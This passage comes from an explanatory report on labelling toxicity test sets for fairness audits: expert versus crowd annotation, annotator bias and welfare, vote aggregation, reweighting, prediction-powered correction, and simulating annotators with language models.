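| Two ("likely prosecutable") | 16 | 16 | 11 |
| One ("unlikely prosecutable") | 32 | 17 | 22 |
| None ("not prosecutable") | 48 | 58 | 59 |

For about half or more of the posts that the crowd labeled hateful, none of the three experts judged the post prosecutable. The number of prosecutable posts depends heavily on how an evaluator combines the experts' votes. Under Greek law, it is 4 if all three must agree, 20 by majority vote, and 52 if one vote is enough.

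These results suggest that experts don't always agree more than crowd workers, at least on criminal law, although Dorner and colleagues expected experts to disagree less than their crowd had. The average chance-corrected agreement between pairs of experts was 0.19 for Greek law, 0.42 for Italian law and 0.43 for UK law, while Röttger and colleagues' lay annotators reached 0.78 with detailed guidelines. The tasks were different, but a statute might produce less agreement than detailed guidelines because legislators don't write statutes as labelling instructions.

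Much of the disagreement was about whether a post could incite violence, which is hard to judge from a single tweet. One post read "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". Two experts thought its wording did not necessarily show a racial motive. The third took into account the political climate and the reference to the wall on the US–Mexico border, and judged the post prosecutable. Korre and colleagues conclude that the instructions should have said whether annotators may use such background. A clearer rule could resolve this kind of dispute, but experts would still disagree in other cases. Trained judges also disagree, and courts of appeal sometimes overturn their decisions.

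Expert disagreement is a reason to calculate a fairness score under more than one voting rule. If a classifier passes both when one of three votes is enough to label a post prosecutable and when all three are required, the disagreement doesn't affect the result. If it passes under only one of these rules, the result depends on a legal question that the experts haven't settled.

Korre and colleagues relabelled only posts that the crowd had called hateful, and most of the comments that the law students labelled were ones the crowd had called toxic. Both studies therefore provide much more evidence about crowd labels that are too strict than about violations the crowd missed. Missed violations can create a false gap between groups, so an evaluator should also have experts check comments that the crowd called harmless. Neither study compared its labels with actual court decisions.

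### Choosing the right kind of expert

Researchers often use the word "expert" loosely. Of the 63 datasets of abusive language that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed, experts or trained workers had labelled 28, crowd workers 21 and professional moderators only 3. An "expert" could be a researcher with a doctorate in the study of prejudice, a member of an attacked group, an undergraduate with modest training, or a specialist in language technology. Vidgen and Derczynski warn that technology specialists may unintentionally leave subtle abuse unlabelled because they know existing classifiers can't detect it. For 27 of the datasets, the creators gave no information about who the annotators were.

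Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, found similar vagueness across machine learning. They reviewed 112 papers that described building a system and mentioned experts or non-experts in the title. Of these, 51 had no explicit criteria for expertise, and for 29 papers Díaz and Smith couldn't infer any. When researchers defined expertise, they mostly relied on degrees, certificates, jobs or years of work, and rarely looked for knowledge gained outside formal education and professional life. Researchers usually brought experts in to supply data or facts, and in only four cases involved them in deciding what the system should predict. The papers cover fields from medicine to fraud detection, so the figures don't describe toxicity research in particular.

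The table matches four kinds of expert with the decisions that a toxicity classifier might feed into.

| Kind of expert | Suitable for | May miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers in the relevant field and country | Police referrals, screening of job or visa applicants | Slang, coded insults, harm that the law permits |
| Professional moderators | Bans and removals under a platform's policy | Subtle abuse, faults in the policy itself |
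| Scholars of prejudice | Drafting or auditing a policy, recognising stereotypes | Whether prejudice breaks the rule, how a particular community talks |
| People with lived experience | Hiding comments in their own community's forum, explaining posts for any decision | Legal and policy limits, differing views within their own group |

A lawyer's field and jurisdiction matter as much as the legal qualification. A criminal lawyer may not know when an employer can lawfully reject an applicant, and knowledge of UK law isn't enough to judge a case in Italy. Korre and colleagues note that the Italian hate speech law doesn't cover gender, so misogynistic posts that might be punishable in Greece or the UK can fall outside it.

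Professional moderators should in principle label consistently, but Vidgen and Derczynski worry that they set a high bar for abuse because their job is to decide what to remove. If a platform has its own moderators label the test set, the test measures only whether the classifier matches current enforcement. Moderators who misread a dialect when enforcing the rules would also misread it when labeling.

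Scholars of prejudice can explain why a question about loans is discriminatory, but a platform still has to decide whether to ban the person who wrote it. People with lived experience may know at once what a gesture means, but they don't represent everyone in their group. Patton and colleagues' two community experts disagreed with each other about aggression on 13.4% of tweets.

Many decisions need more than one kind of knowledge. Korre and colleagues' experts spent much of their time working out hashtags, abbreviations and slang before they could apply any law. An evaluator could have people from the community explain what a post means and a lawyer decide whether a post with that meaning is a crime. Platforms in the EU must already have appropriately qualified staff supervise many complaints about moderation, and those staff could help with labelling too.

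### Expert labels can carry bias

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, including the one Waseem's activists had labelled. They then ran the classifiers on tweets they call Black-aligned and White-aligned, which came from users whose language resembled that typical of Black or of white neighbourhoods in the US. The table shows the share of each group of tweets that each classifier flagged, with ratios calculated from unrounded figures.

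| Who labelled the training data | Category | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Researchers (Waseem and Hovy) | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Researchers (Golbeck and colleagues) | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Crowd workers in the US | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Crowd workers (Founta and colleagues) | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |

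The classifier trained on activists' labels flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist at twice the rate of White-aligned ones, though Davidson and colleagues had no reason to expect a racial difference in sexism. Classifiers trained on crowd labels had ratios in the same range. The activist-trained classifier's gap in percentage points was the smallest of those for sexism and hate speech because it flagged so few tweets from either group.

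The cause may be the way the tweets were collected rather than the activists' judgement. Researchers had searched for particular words and phrases, so the classifier may have learned from a lopsided sample. Davidson and colleagues also measured only how often the classifiers flagged tweets, not how often they were wrong, because the tweets in the comparison had no labels for abuse. The result still shows that hiring experts doesn't guarantee a fair classifier. People who know a lot about sexism don't necessarily know African American English. If a test covers a dialect, the evaluator should include people who speak it among the experts and check whether the other experts mislabel harmless comments written in it.

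### Cost, pay and exposure to abuse

In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) paid about $5,000 in total, or 17 cents per label, to have three Mechanical Turk workers label each of 9,667 tweets. Korre and colleagues' legal experts each needed about ten hours for 100 posts, three to study the laws and seven to judge the posts. At a hypothetical wage of $60 an hour, each expert would cost $6 per post, or $2 per judgement under one law, which is about 12 times the crowd's price. Experts cost more partly because they spend longer on each judgement. Korre and colleagues' experts averaged 84 seconds, not counting their reading, while Hettiachchi and colleagues' crowd workers spent about 14 seconds on a tweet.

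Vidgen and Derczynski suggest that paying crowd workers an ethical wage may cost about as much as hiring trained experts.

An evaluator also doesn't need experts to label everything. If experts check 100 randomly chosen "toxic" labels and reject 30, the share of wrong labels among all the "toxic" labels is probably between 21% and 39%. In the earlier example of a classifier that seemed fair to groups A and B, 17% was enough to reverse the verdict, so this small sample would justify rejecting the crowd's result.

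Software could help choose further posts for the experts. Patton and colleagues trained a program to predict where students and community experts would disagree, and it did much better than chance after only 50 tweets. But it relied on what the images showed, and a text-only version was much weaker. As in a pilot, the evaluator must keep posts chosen this way separate from the random sample.

The law students were volunteers, as were the experts in Korre and colleagues' study, and Díaz and Smith found that papers rarely mention experts' pay. Asking for ten unpaid hours may exclude some people with the most relevant experience, because they can't afford to work for free. An hourly wage is better than a fee per post, because it covers the time spent reading the rule and discussing hard cases. Experts' pay also shouldn't depend on whether they agree with anyone. One crowd worker told Hettiachchi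 and colleagues that "being subjective is a big no-no", because requesters may refuse to pay for it. Experts with the same worry would hide disagreement that the evaluator needs to see.

Rahman and colleagues warn that long exposure to disturbing posts may damage annotators' health, and note that research on hate speech datasets has largely ignored this. People with lived experience may be especially at risk, because they read abuse about themselves or recognise someone they knew who has died. Community experts working with Patton and colleagues looked at one image and recognised drawings of local rappers who had been killed.

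Korre and colleagues told their experts about the potential harm beforehand and obtained written consent, and their institution's ethics committee assessed the work. An evaluator should also limit how much abuse a person reads in a day, offer support, and let people skip a post or stop without losing pay. The dataset should mark which posts people skipped. If people avoid the worst abuse about their own group and the evaluator drops those posts, the test set will make that abuse look milder than it is.

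### A labelling procedure

1. Choose the kind of expert that suits the decision. Díaz and Smith recommend asking who else has relevant knowledge but lacks formal credentials. Recruit at least three people of each kind, since two can only agree or disagree. Record their field, training, years of experience, country and connection to the groups in the test. Vidgen and Derczynski would also record whether they have been targets of online abuse, which none of the 63 datasets did systematically.

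2. Write the rule that the experts will apply. It should state which law or policy counts, how much background they may consider and how to treat irony. Smaller questions can help. According to Korre and colleagues, Zufall and colleagues (2022) divided EU hate speech law into questions about whom a post targets and what conduct it involves. Agreement on these was between 0.52 and 0.70, compared with 0.33 to 0.43 on whether the post was punishable. Test the rule on a small batch before the main task. Rahman and colleagues' pilot revealed that workers were labelling pornographic tweets as hateful, so the researchers revised their guidelines.

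3. Have each expert label alone, without seeing the other experts' answers, the crowd's labels or the classifier's scores. Mix comments that the crowd called toxic with comments that it called harmless. Ask the experts to mark the words and the part of the rule that led to each decision, and repeat a few comments to see whether they give the same answer twice.

4. Measure agreement before anyone discusses the labels, and do so separately for comments about each group. Use a measure that corrects for chance. Patton and colleagues' two students gave the same answer about aggression on 94% of tweets, but only because both nearly always answered "no". They agreed that a tweet was aggressive in only about 1% of cases, and the correlation between their labels was just 0.23.

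5. Discuss the disagreements and find out what caused them. Some will be slips, like the wrong codes that Patton and colleagues' community experts admitted to choosing by accident. Others will come from a missing fact or an unclear rule. Experts can correct a slip or reconsider a post after learning what a word means, but nobody should change a label just to reach a consensus. If the discussion changes the rule, the experts need to relabel every comment that the change affects.

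6. Record the dissent that remains, since a majority vote can hide it on a panel of three lawyers as easily as in a crowd. Keep each person's original label, any revised label and the reason for the change.

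## Repairing a label set: combining, reweighting and simulating annotators

An evaluator who has every individual label can combine the votes in a new way without paying anyone. Reweighting the votes costs more because it requires data about the annotators and the target population, and correcting the score requires a sample of expert labels. An evaluator who uses a language model to simulate missing annotators still needs real people to check its answers.

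### Combining the same votes differently

Two comments from Goyal and colleagues' study show how much a label can depend on the rule for combining votes. Four of the five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did. All five LGBTQ raters, but no control raters, gave the same label to a comment claiming that homosexuality is a deviation from normal behaviour. The table applies five rules to each comment's ten votes.

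| Rule | Fear for gay relatives | Homosexuality as a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of control raters | Toxic | Non-toxic |
| Majority of LGBTQ raters | Non-toxic | Toxic |
| Majority of all ten | Non-toxic (4 of 10) | Non-toxic (5 of 10) |
| Any objection counts | Toxic | Toxic |
| Jury with 7 LGBTQ and 5 control seats | Non-toxic (4 of 12) | Toxic (7 of 12) |

The last row assumes that jurors vote in the same proportions as the raters from their group. With six LGBTQ seats instead of seven, the vote on the second comment would be tied and the label would change. This fits Chen and Lee's simulations, in which a voting panel protected a minority as well as it protected others only when the minority held most of the seats.

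*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation research, argues that majority voting typically imposes a Western, white, male perspective. That description fits an American pool of annotators better than CrowdFlower's, in which Venezuelans probably outnumbered Americans, but majority voting lets the largest group in any pool outvote the rest.

Labeling a comment toxic if any worker objects prevents this but produces many false alarms. Suppose each worker independently has a 5% chance of calling a harmless comment toxic by mistake. With three workers, at least one will do so on 14% of harmless comments, and with ten workers on 40%. Civil Comments typically has between 3 and 10 workers per comment, so a label would depend partly on how many people rated the comment. The rule can also make a classifier look better than it is, because a single mistaken vote makes a false positive count as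 correct. A more careful version would require at least two objections from members of the group that the comment mentions.

Another family of rules gives more weight to reliable workers. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, traces these rules to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene. The method assumes that each item has one true label, and it estimates those labels and each annotator's error rates together. This works well against careless annotation. But it treats disagreement as a sign of unreliability, so LGBTQ raters who consistently dissent from a larger group could be rated unreliable and given less weight. A newer method, NUTMEG, reduces this problem by estimating a separate label for each demographic group.

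CROWDLAB, also in the survey, treats a classifier's predictions as labels from an additional annotator. An evaluator should not do this with the classifier under test, because its mistakes would then influence the labels used to detect them.

### Juries and models of individual annotators

Few comments have enough votes to fill a twelve-seat jury, let alone one with seven LGBTQ members. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) therefore predicts the missing votes. Its dataset contains 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. A language model represents the comment, and is combined with a recommender system like those that predict how a viewer will rate a film. The combined model uses each annotator's past ratings and demographic traits to predict how that person would rate a new comment.

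The user chooses the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for example six women and six men, split evenly between four ethnic groups. The program then draws 100 juries with that makeup, predicts each juror's rating, and averages the ratings within each jury. The verdict is the median of the 100 averages. The program can also search for the smallest change to the jury's makeup that would reverse the verdict.

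On comments not used in training, the jury model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. A version given only the annotators' groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individual annotators. The standard classifier was much more accurate for some groups than for others, with an average error of 0.83 for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators. The jury model reduced these errors to 0.62 and 0.65.

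Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries, and analysed the choices of 16. The share of non-white members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original pool, and the juries' decisions differed from a standard classifier's 13.6% of the time. Some of these differences may come from the change of model rather than the change of jurors. Pairs of annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time on the comments whose labels changed, compared with 37.2% on the rest.

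Jury learning makes someone state whose opinions count, which majority voting does not. That doesn't guarantee a good choice, because a developer can still leave out a group. Juries also can't include people who never labelled any of the data. The researchers had to drop about 4% of the moderators' juror descriptions because the dataset had too few people who fitted them. Gordon and colleagues want organisations to publish the composition of their juries.

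Using jury verdicts as test labels is also a problem because the verdicts are predictions, so the test would compare one model with another. When the researchers checked predicted averages against the real ratings of 550 groups of ten people, the predictions were off by 0.27 points on average. That is accurate enough for clear cases. But the cut-off between toxic and non-toxic was 1 point, and many disputed comments presumably lie close to it. Collecting real votes from the chosen jurors on a sample of comments would show how often the predicted label is wrong.

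*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) compares majority voting with models that predict each annotator's label. Suppose one of three annotators calls a post hateful, so the majority label is "not hateful", but such a model predicts that 60% of the whole pool would call it hateful. If the prediction is right, the majority label depended on which three people happened to see the post. The model can correct for that chance, but not for who was in the pool.

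The best-known version of this approach gives every annotator a separate output, which needs many labels per person. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, tested it on two datasets with more than 2,000 annotators each, many of whom supplied about 20 training labels or fewer. They scored predictions of individual labels with F1, which combines the share of "toxic" predictions that are right with the share of "toxic" labels that the model finds. On toxic comments, a model trained on majority votes scored 0.486 and the model with separate outputs scored 0.543. Their own model, which used eight demographic traits in combination, scored 0.645.

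Zhang and Çöltekin think that too little data per annotator also explains why Orlikowski and colleagues found no benefit from demographic information in the same toxicity dataset. This is plausible, but many annotators appeared in both the training and test data. Eight traits together can come close to identifying a person, so the model may have learned individuals' habits as well as group differences.

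Two other approaches suit large pools. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how much they agree with each other, which could reveal a consistent minority even if nobody recorded their demographics. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein predict which group a text targets and how members of that group would rate it. This could help when the group makes up only a small part of the pool, though the pool must still include some of its members.

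### Reweighting the pool

Survey researchers have long had a cheaper way to deal with an unrepresentative sample. They give each person a poststratification weight:

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the pool

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply this to annotators. PAIR stands for Population-Aligned Instance Replication. In their example, type A people are less likely to find a tweet offensive and type B people are more likely to. The population contains equal numbers of each, but two thirds of the annotators are type A. The weights are

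- type A: 0.5 / (2/3) = 0.75
- type B: 0.5 / (1/3) = 1.5

Suppose six type A and three type B annotators label a tweet, and one of the As and all three Bs call it offensive. That is 4 of 9 votes, or 44%, so an ordinary majority vote labels the tweet "not offensive". The weighted share is

(1 × 0.75 + 3 × 1.5) / (6 × 0.75 + 3 × 1.5) = 5.25 / 9 = 58%

and the label changes. To use the weights in training without altering the training program, PAIR multiplies them by 4/3, which gives 1 and 2, and then copies each type B label once.

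Eckman and colleagues tested the method in a simulation. They took 3,000 tweets with 12 real labels each, then generated new labels by lowering the chance that type A annotators would call a tweet offensive and raising it for type B, by 5 to 30 percentage points. They trained classifiers on labels from a balanced pool, from two pools with too many type A annotators, and from a skewed pool that PAIR had corrected.

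To measure calibration, they compared each classifier's predicted probability with the share of the original annotators who had called the tweet offensive. Classifiers trained on the skewed pools were worse calibrated, and increasingly so as the two types moved further apart. The classifier trained on the corrected pool did about as well as the one trained on the balanced pool. F1 was similar for all four, so a developer who looked only at F1 would not have noticed that the pool was skewed.

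The results for hate speech were less clear. Annotators had applied this label much less often, and over a wide range of settings the skewed pools produced better calibration than the balanced one. PAIR showed no clear benefit, but it seemed to help again when the researchers repeated the test on tweets that had divided the original annotators fairly evenly.

Eckman and colleagues did not measure fairness across groups, so it is unknown whether PAIR would narrow a gap in false positive rates. Their simulated annotators were of only two types, which differed by the same amount on nearly every tweet. With real groups, the one more likely to call a comment toxic often varies by comment. Weights can still help then, because they apply to each comment's votes separately, but only if enough members of each group labelled the comment.

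Large weights also make the labels less precise. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision is

effective number = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

For the nine annotators in the example, this is 8, so little is lost. But suppose a group makes up 30% of a newspaper's readers and only 20 of the 1,000 workers in its pool. Each of the 20 gets a weight of 15, and the 1,000 workers are equivalent to about 200 equally weighted ones. If one of the 20 is careless or unusually strict, that worker's mistakes count 21 times as much as those of a worker outside the group.

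Reweighting can't represent a group with no raters in the pool, because the formula divides by the group's share of the pool, which is zero. Ghosh and colleagues couldn't recruit any raters in Jamaica, so they had no Jamaican votes to weight. An evaluator could merge Jamaica with the United States into a category called "the Americas" and get a valid weight, but the extra weight would go to raters in the United States.

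Weighting also assumes that a group's members in the annotator pool judge comments the way its members outside the pool do. Giving more weight to Indian workers who are urban, fluent in English and experienced at online tasks does not produce the opinions of Indians who are none of these things. Eckman and colleagues add that weighting reduces bias only if the traits it uses are related to the labels. They also warn that some annotators misreport their traits and that good population figures can be hard to find. For a decision about hiding comments, the evaluator needs figures on the site's readers rather than a national census.

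Weighting workers' votes also can't add expertise that none of them have, such as knowing when a threat becomes a crime.

### Correcting the score with an expert sample

Experts can correct a fairness score without labelling the whole test set. In the earlier example of a classifier that seemed fair to groups A and B, the crowd called 200 of the 1,000 comments about B toxic. The measured false positive rate was 35 of 800, or 4.4%. Suppose experts relabel 50 of the 200, chosen at random, and find that 25 are harmless, all of which the classifier had flagged. Scaled up, this means that about 100 of the 200 comments are harmless comments that the classifier wrongly flagged. The corrected rate is

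(35 + 100) / (800 + 100) = 135 / 900 = 15%

which is the true figure. Because the experts checked only 50 labels, the number of harmless comments among the 200 could be anywhere from about 76 to 124, which puts the false positive rate between about 12.7% and 17.2%. The rate for A was 5%, so even the lower figure leaves a gap far above the 3 points that the evaluator was willing to accept. This range doesn't include the sampling error of the test set itself.

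The correction assumes that the crowd's 800 "non-toxic" labels are right, so the experts need to check those too. Only 35 of these comments were flagged, so the experts can relabel all 35. If 20 turned out to be toxic, the corrected rate would fall to 115 of 880, or 13.1%. Suppose instead that the experts find no errors in the 35, and none in a random sample of 100 of the 765 unflagged comments. Up to about 3% of the 765, or 23 comments, could still be toxic. That would raise the false positive rate only slightly, to 15.4%, but the share of toxic comments caught could fall from 90% to 73%. A sample large enough to estimate the false positive rate may therefore be much too small to estimate how much abuse is missed. The experts must also check the labels for A, because errors there affect the gap just as much.

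Prediction-powered inference is a general version of this correction. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for researchers who have a few reliable measurements and many cheap predictions. For an average, the estimate is

average of the cheap labels + average of (expert label − cheap label) in the expert sample

The cheap labels can come from a crowd, a classifier or a language model. Suppose experts label a random 100 of the 1,000 comments about B. The crowd called 20 of the 100 toxic, and the experts reject 10 of those but agree with the crowd's other labels. The average difference between the expert and crowd labels is −10 percentage points, so the estimated toxic share falls from the crowd's 20% to 10%.

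A false positive rate is not a simple average, but Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, express it through three averages that the evaluator can estimate for each group:

false positive rate = (share flagged − share both flagged and toxic) / (1 − share toxic)

The classifier flagged 22.5% of the comments about B, which the evaluator can count without labels. By the crowd's labels, 19% were both flagged and toxic. If the classifier flagged all 10 comments whose toxic labels the experts rejected, this figure falls to 9%, and the false positive rate is (0.225 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.10), again 15%.

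The method stays unbiased even when the cheap labels are biased, but inaccurate cheap labels can make it less precise than using the expert sample alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses a version that multiplies the cheap labels by a constant λ in both parts of the formula. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the expert labels, and at λ = 1 it uses the cheap labels in full. In the example, the standard error of the toxic share is 3.0 points with λ = 0, 3.3 points with λ = 1, and 2.3 points with the best value, about 0.45. The crowd's labels are still useful even though half of their "toxic" labels for B are wrong.

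Gao and Gronsbell use a related method, which learns from the labelled cases how likely each unlabelled case is to be positive. In two medical audits, it reduced the variance of the estimates by about half, roughly as much as doubling the number of expert labels would. The reduction might be smaller or larger for toxicity labels, depending on how well the information available for the unlabelled cases predicts the experts' judgement.

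*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) lists toxicity ratings among the method's uses and explains what can invalidate it. The expert sample must come from the same population of comments as the rest. If the evaluator sends experts only the most doubtful comments, their corrections will not apply to ordinary ones. The evaluator can sample some kinds of comment more often, but then has to weight the results accordingly. The model that supplies the cheap labels must not have been trained on the expert sample, or its errors there will be unusually small and the margin of error will be too narrow.

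Skipped posts cause a subtler problem. If experts skip the worst abuse, whether a label is missing depends on what it would have been. Song and colleagues show that this biases every method they tested, including the one that uses only expert labels. The evaluator should therefore pass skipped posts to another expert and calculate how the result would change if all the posts that remain unlabelled were toxic.

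### Simulating missing annotators with language models

If no Nigerian annotators are available, an evaluator might describe a Nigerian reader to a language model and ask how that person would label a comment. Eckman et al. cite two 2025 papers, by Sun et al. and Orlikowski et al., that found such demographic prompts less effective for subjective judgements.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, explain some of the mixed results. They tested nine language models on three datasets, including *D3CODE*, whose annotators came from 21 countries. In one condition, the model was given only the text. In another, it was also given the annotator's demographic profile and had to reason about how such a person might react. The researchers compared the model's answers with the labels of individual annotators, of each demographic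 group, and of all annotators together. The table gives averages over all models and datasets. Guessing would achieve a balanced accuracy of 50%.

| Target of the prediction | Balanced accuracy, text only | Balanced accuracy, with profile and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One person's label | 58.7% | 58.8% |
| A group's label | 63.0% | 63.9% |
| All annotators' label | 67.3% | 69.0% |

The profile made almost no difference to predictions about individuals. It helped more with the overall label, where the correlation between the predicted and actual share of people who took offence rose from 0.43 to 0.54.

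Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to averaging. People's labels vary for many reasons unrelated to demographics. Averaging shrinks this variation in proportion to the number of people averaged, but systematic differences between groups remain. In their data, no single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels on the same text. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

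In one example from *D3CODE*, a trained model correctly predicted that most people would not find a text offensive but that a Japanese annotator would, because of the topic's history. An American crowd worker might have missed that connection. But a balanced accuracy of 64% for a group's label is far too low for a fairness test, in which a few dozen wrong labels can reverse the result. The averages also don't show whether the models predicted annotators' labels better in some countries than in others, which an evaluator in Nigeria would need to know.

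The two commercial models in the prompting test, GPT-4o-mini and Haiku 4.5, were small, and stronger models may do better. Training four open models did not solve the problem. Their balanced accuracy for individuals was 58.3% without the profile and 56.5% with the profile and reasoning.

A model used as an expert has to apply a written rule rather than guess a stranger's reaction. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?*, gave models the same guidelines as human experts in finance, biomedicine and law. The best model, GPT-4o, matched the experts' labels 67.8% of the time. On the two legal tasks, it scored 82.2% for identifying clauses in contracts but 44.4% for recognising the purpose of a passage in a court decision.

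These models are two years old and current ones are much more capable, so the figures are a poor guide to what a model can do today. The tasks also didn't involve hate speech. Still, the difference in results between the two legal tasks is a reason to test a model on the exact policy and kind of comment in question, instead of relying on its general legal ability.

Tseng and colleagues also had three models discuss their answers and vote. This did slightly better than the average single model but no better than the best one. Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to switch from correct answers to the others' answers. Agreement among several models is therefore weak evidence that a label is right, especially if the models were trained on similar data. It is weaker still if the classifier under test was trained on the same models' labels and shares their mistakes.

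Simulated annotators have the same geographic limit as crowd labels. An evaluator needs judgements from Jamaican readers to check whether a model predicts them accurately. Good results for American or Indian readers aren't enough, since the model's training data may cover those countries much better. Simulating experts has a similar limit, because only people who know the policy or the law can confirm that the model applies it correctly.

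A model can reduce the number of people needed. An evaluator could have it label every comment in the test set, recruit local readers or qualified experts to label a random sample, and combine the two sets of labels with prediction-powered inference. If the model is good, the margin of error will be smaller than with the human sample alone, and a suitable λ will limit the influence of a poor model's labels. The human labels should be new, because the model may have seen public datasets during training. Without a human sample, the evaluator cannot estimate the correction, and the score measures only how well the classifier agrees with the model.
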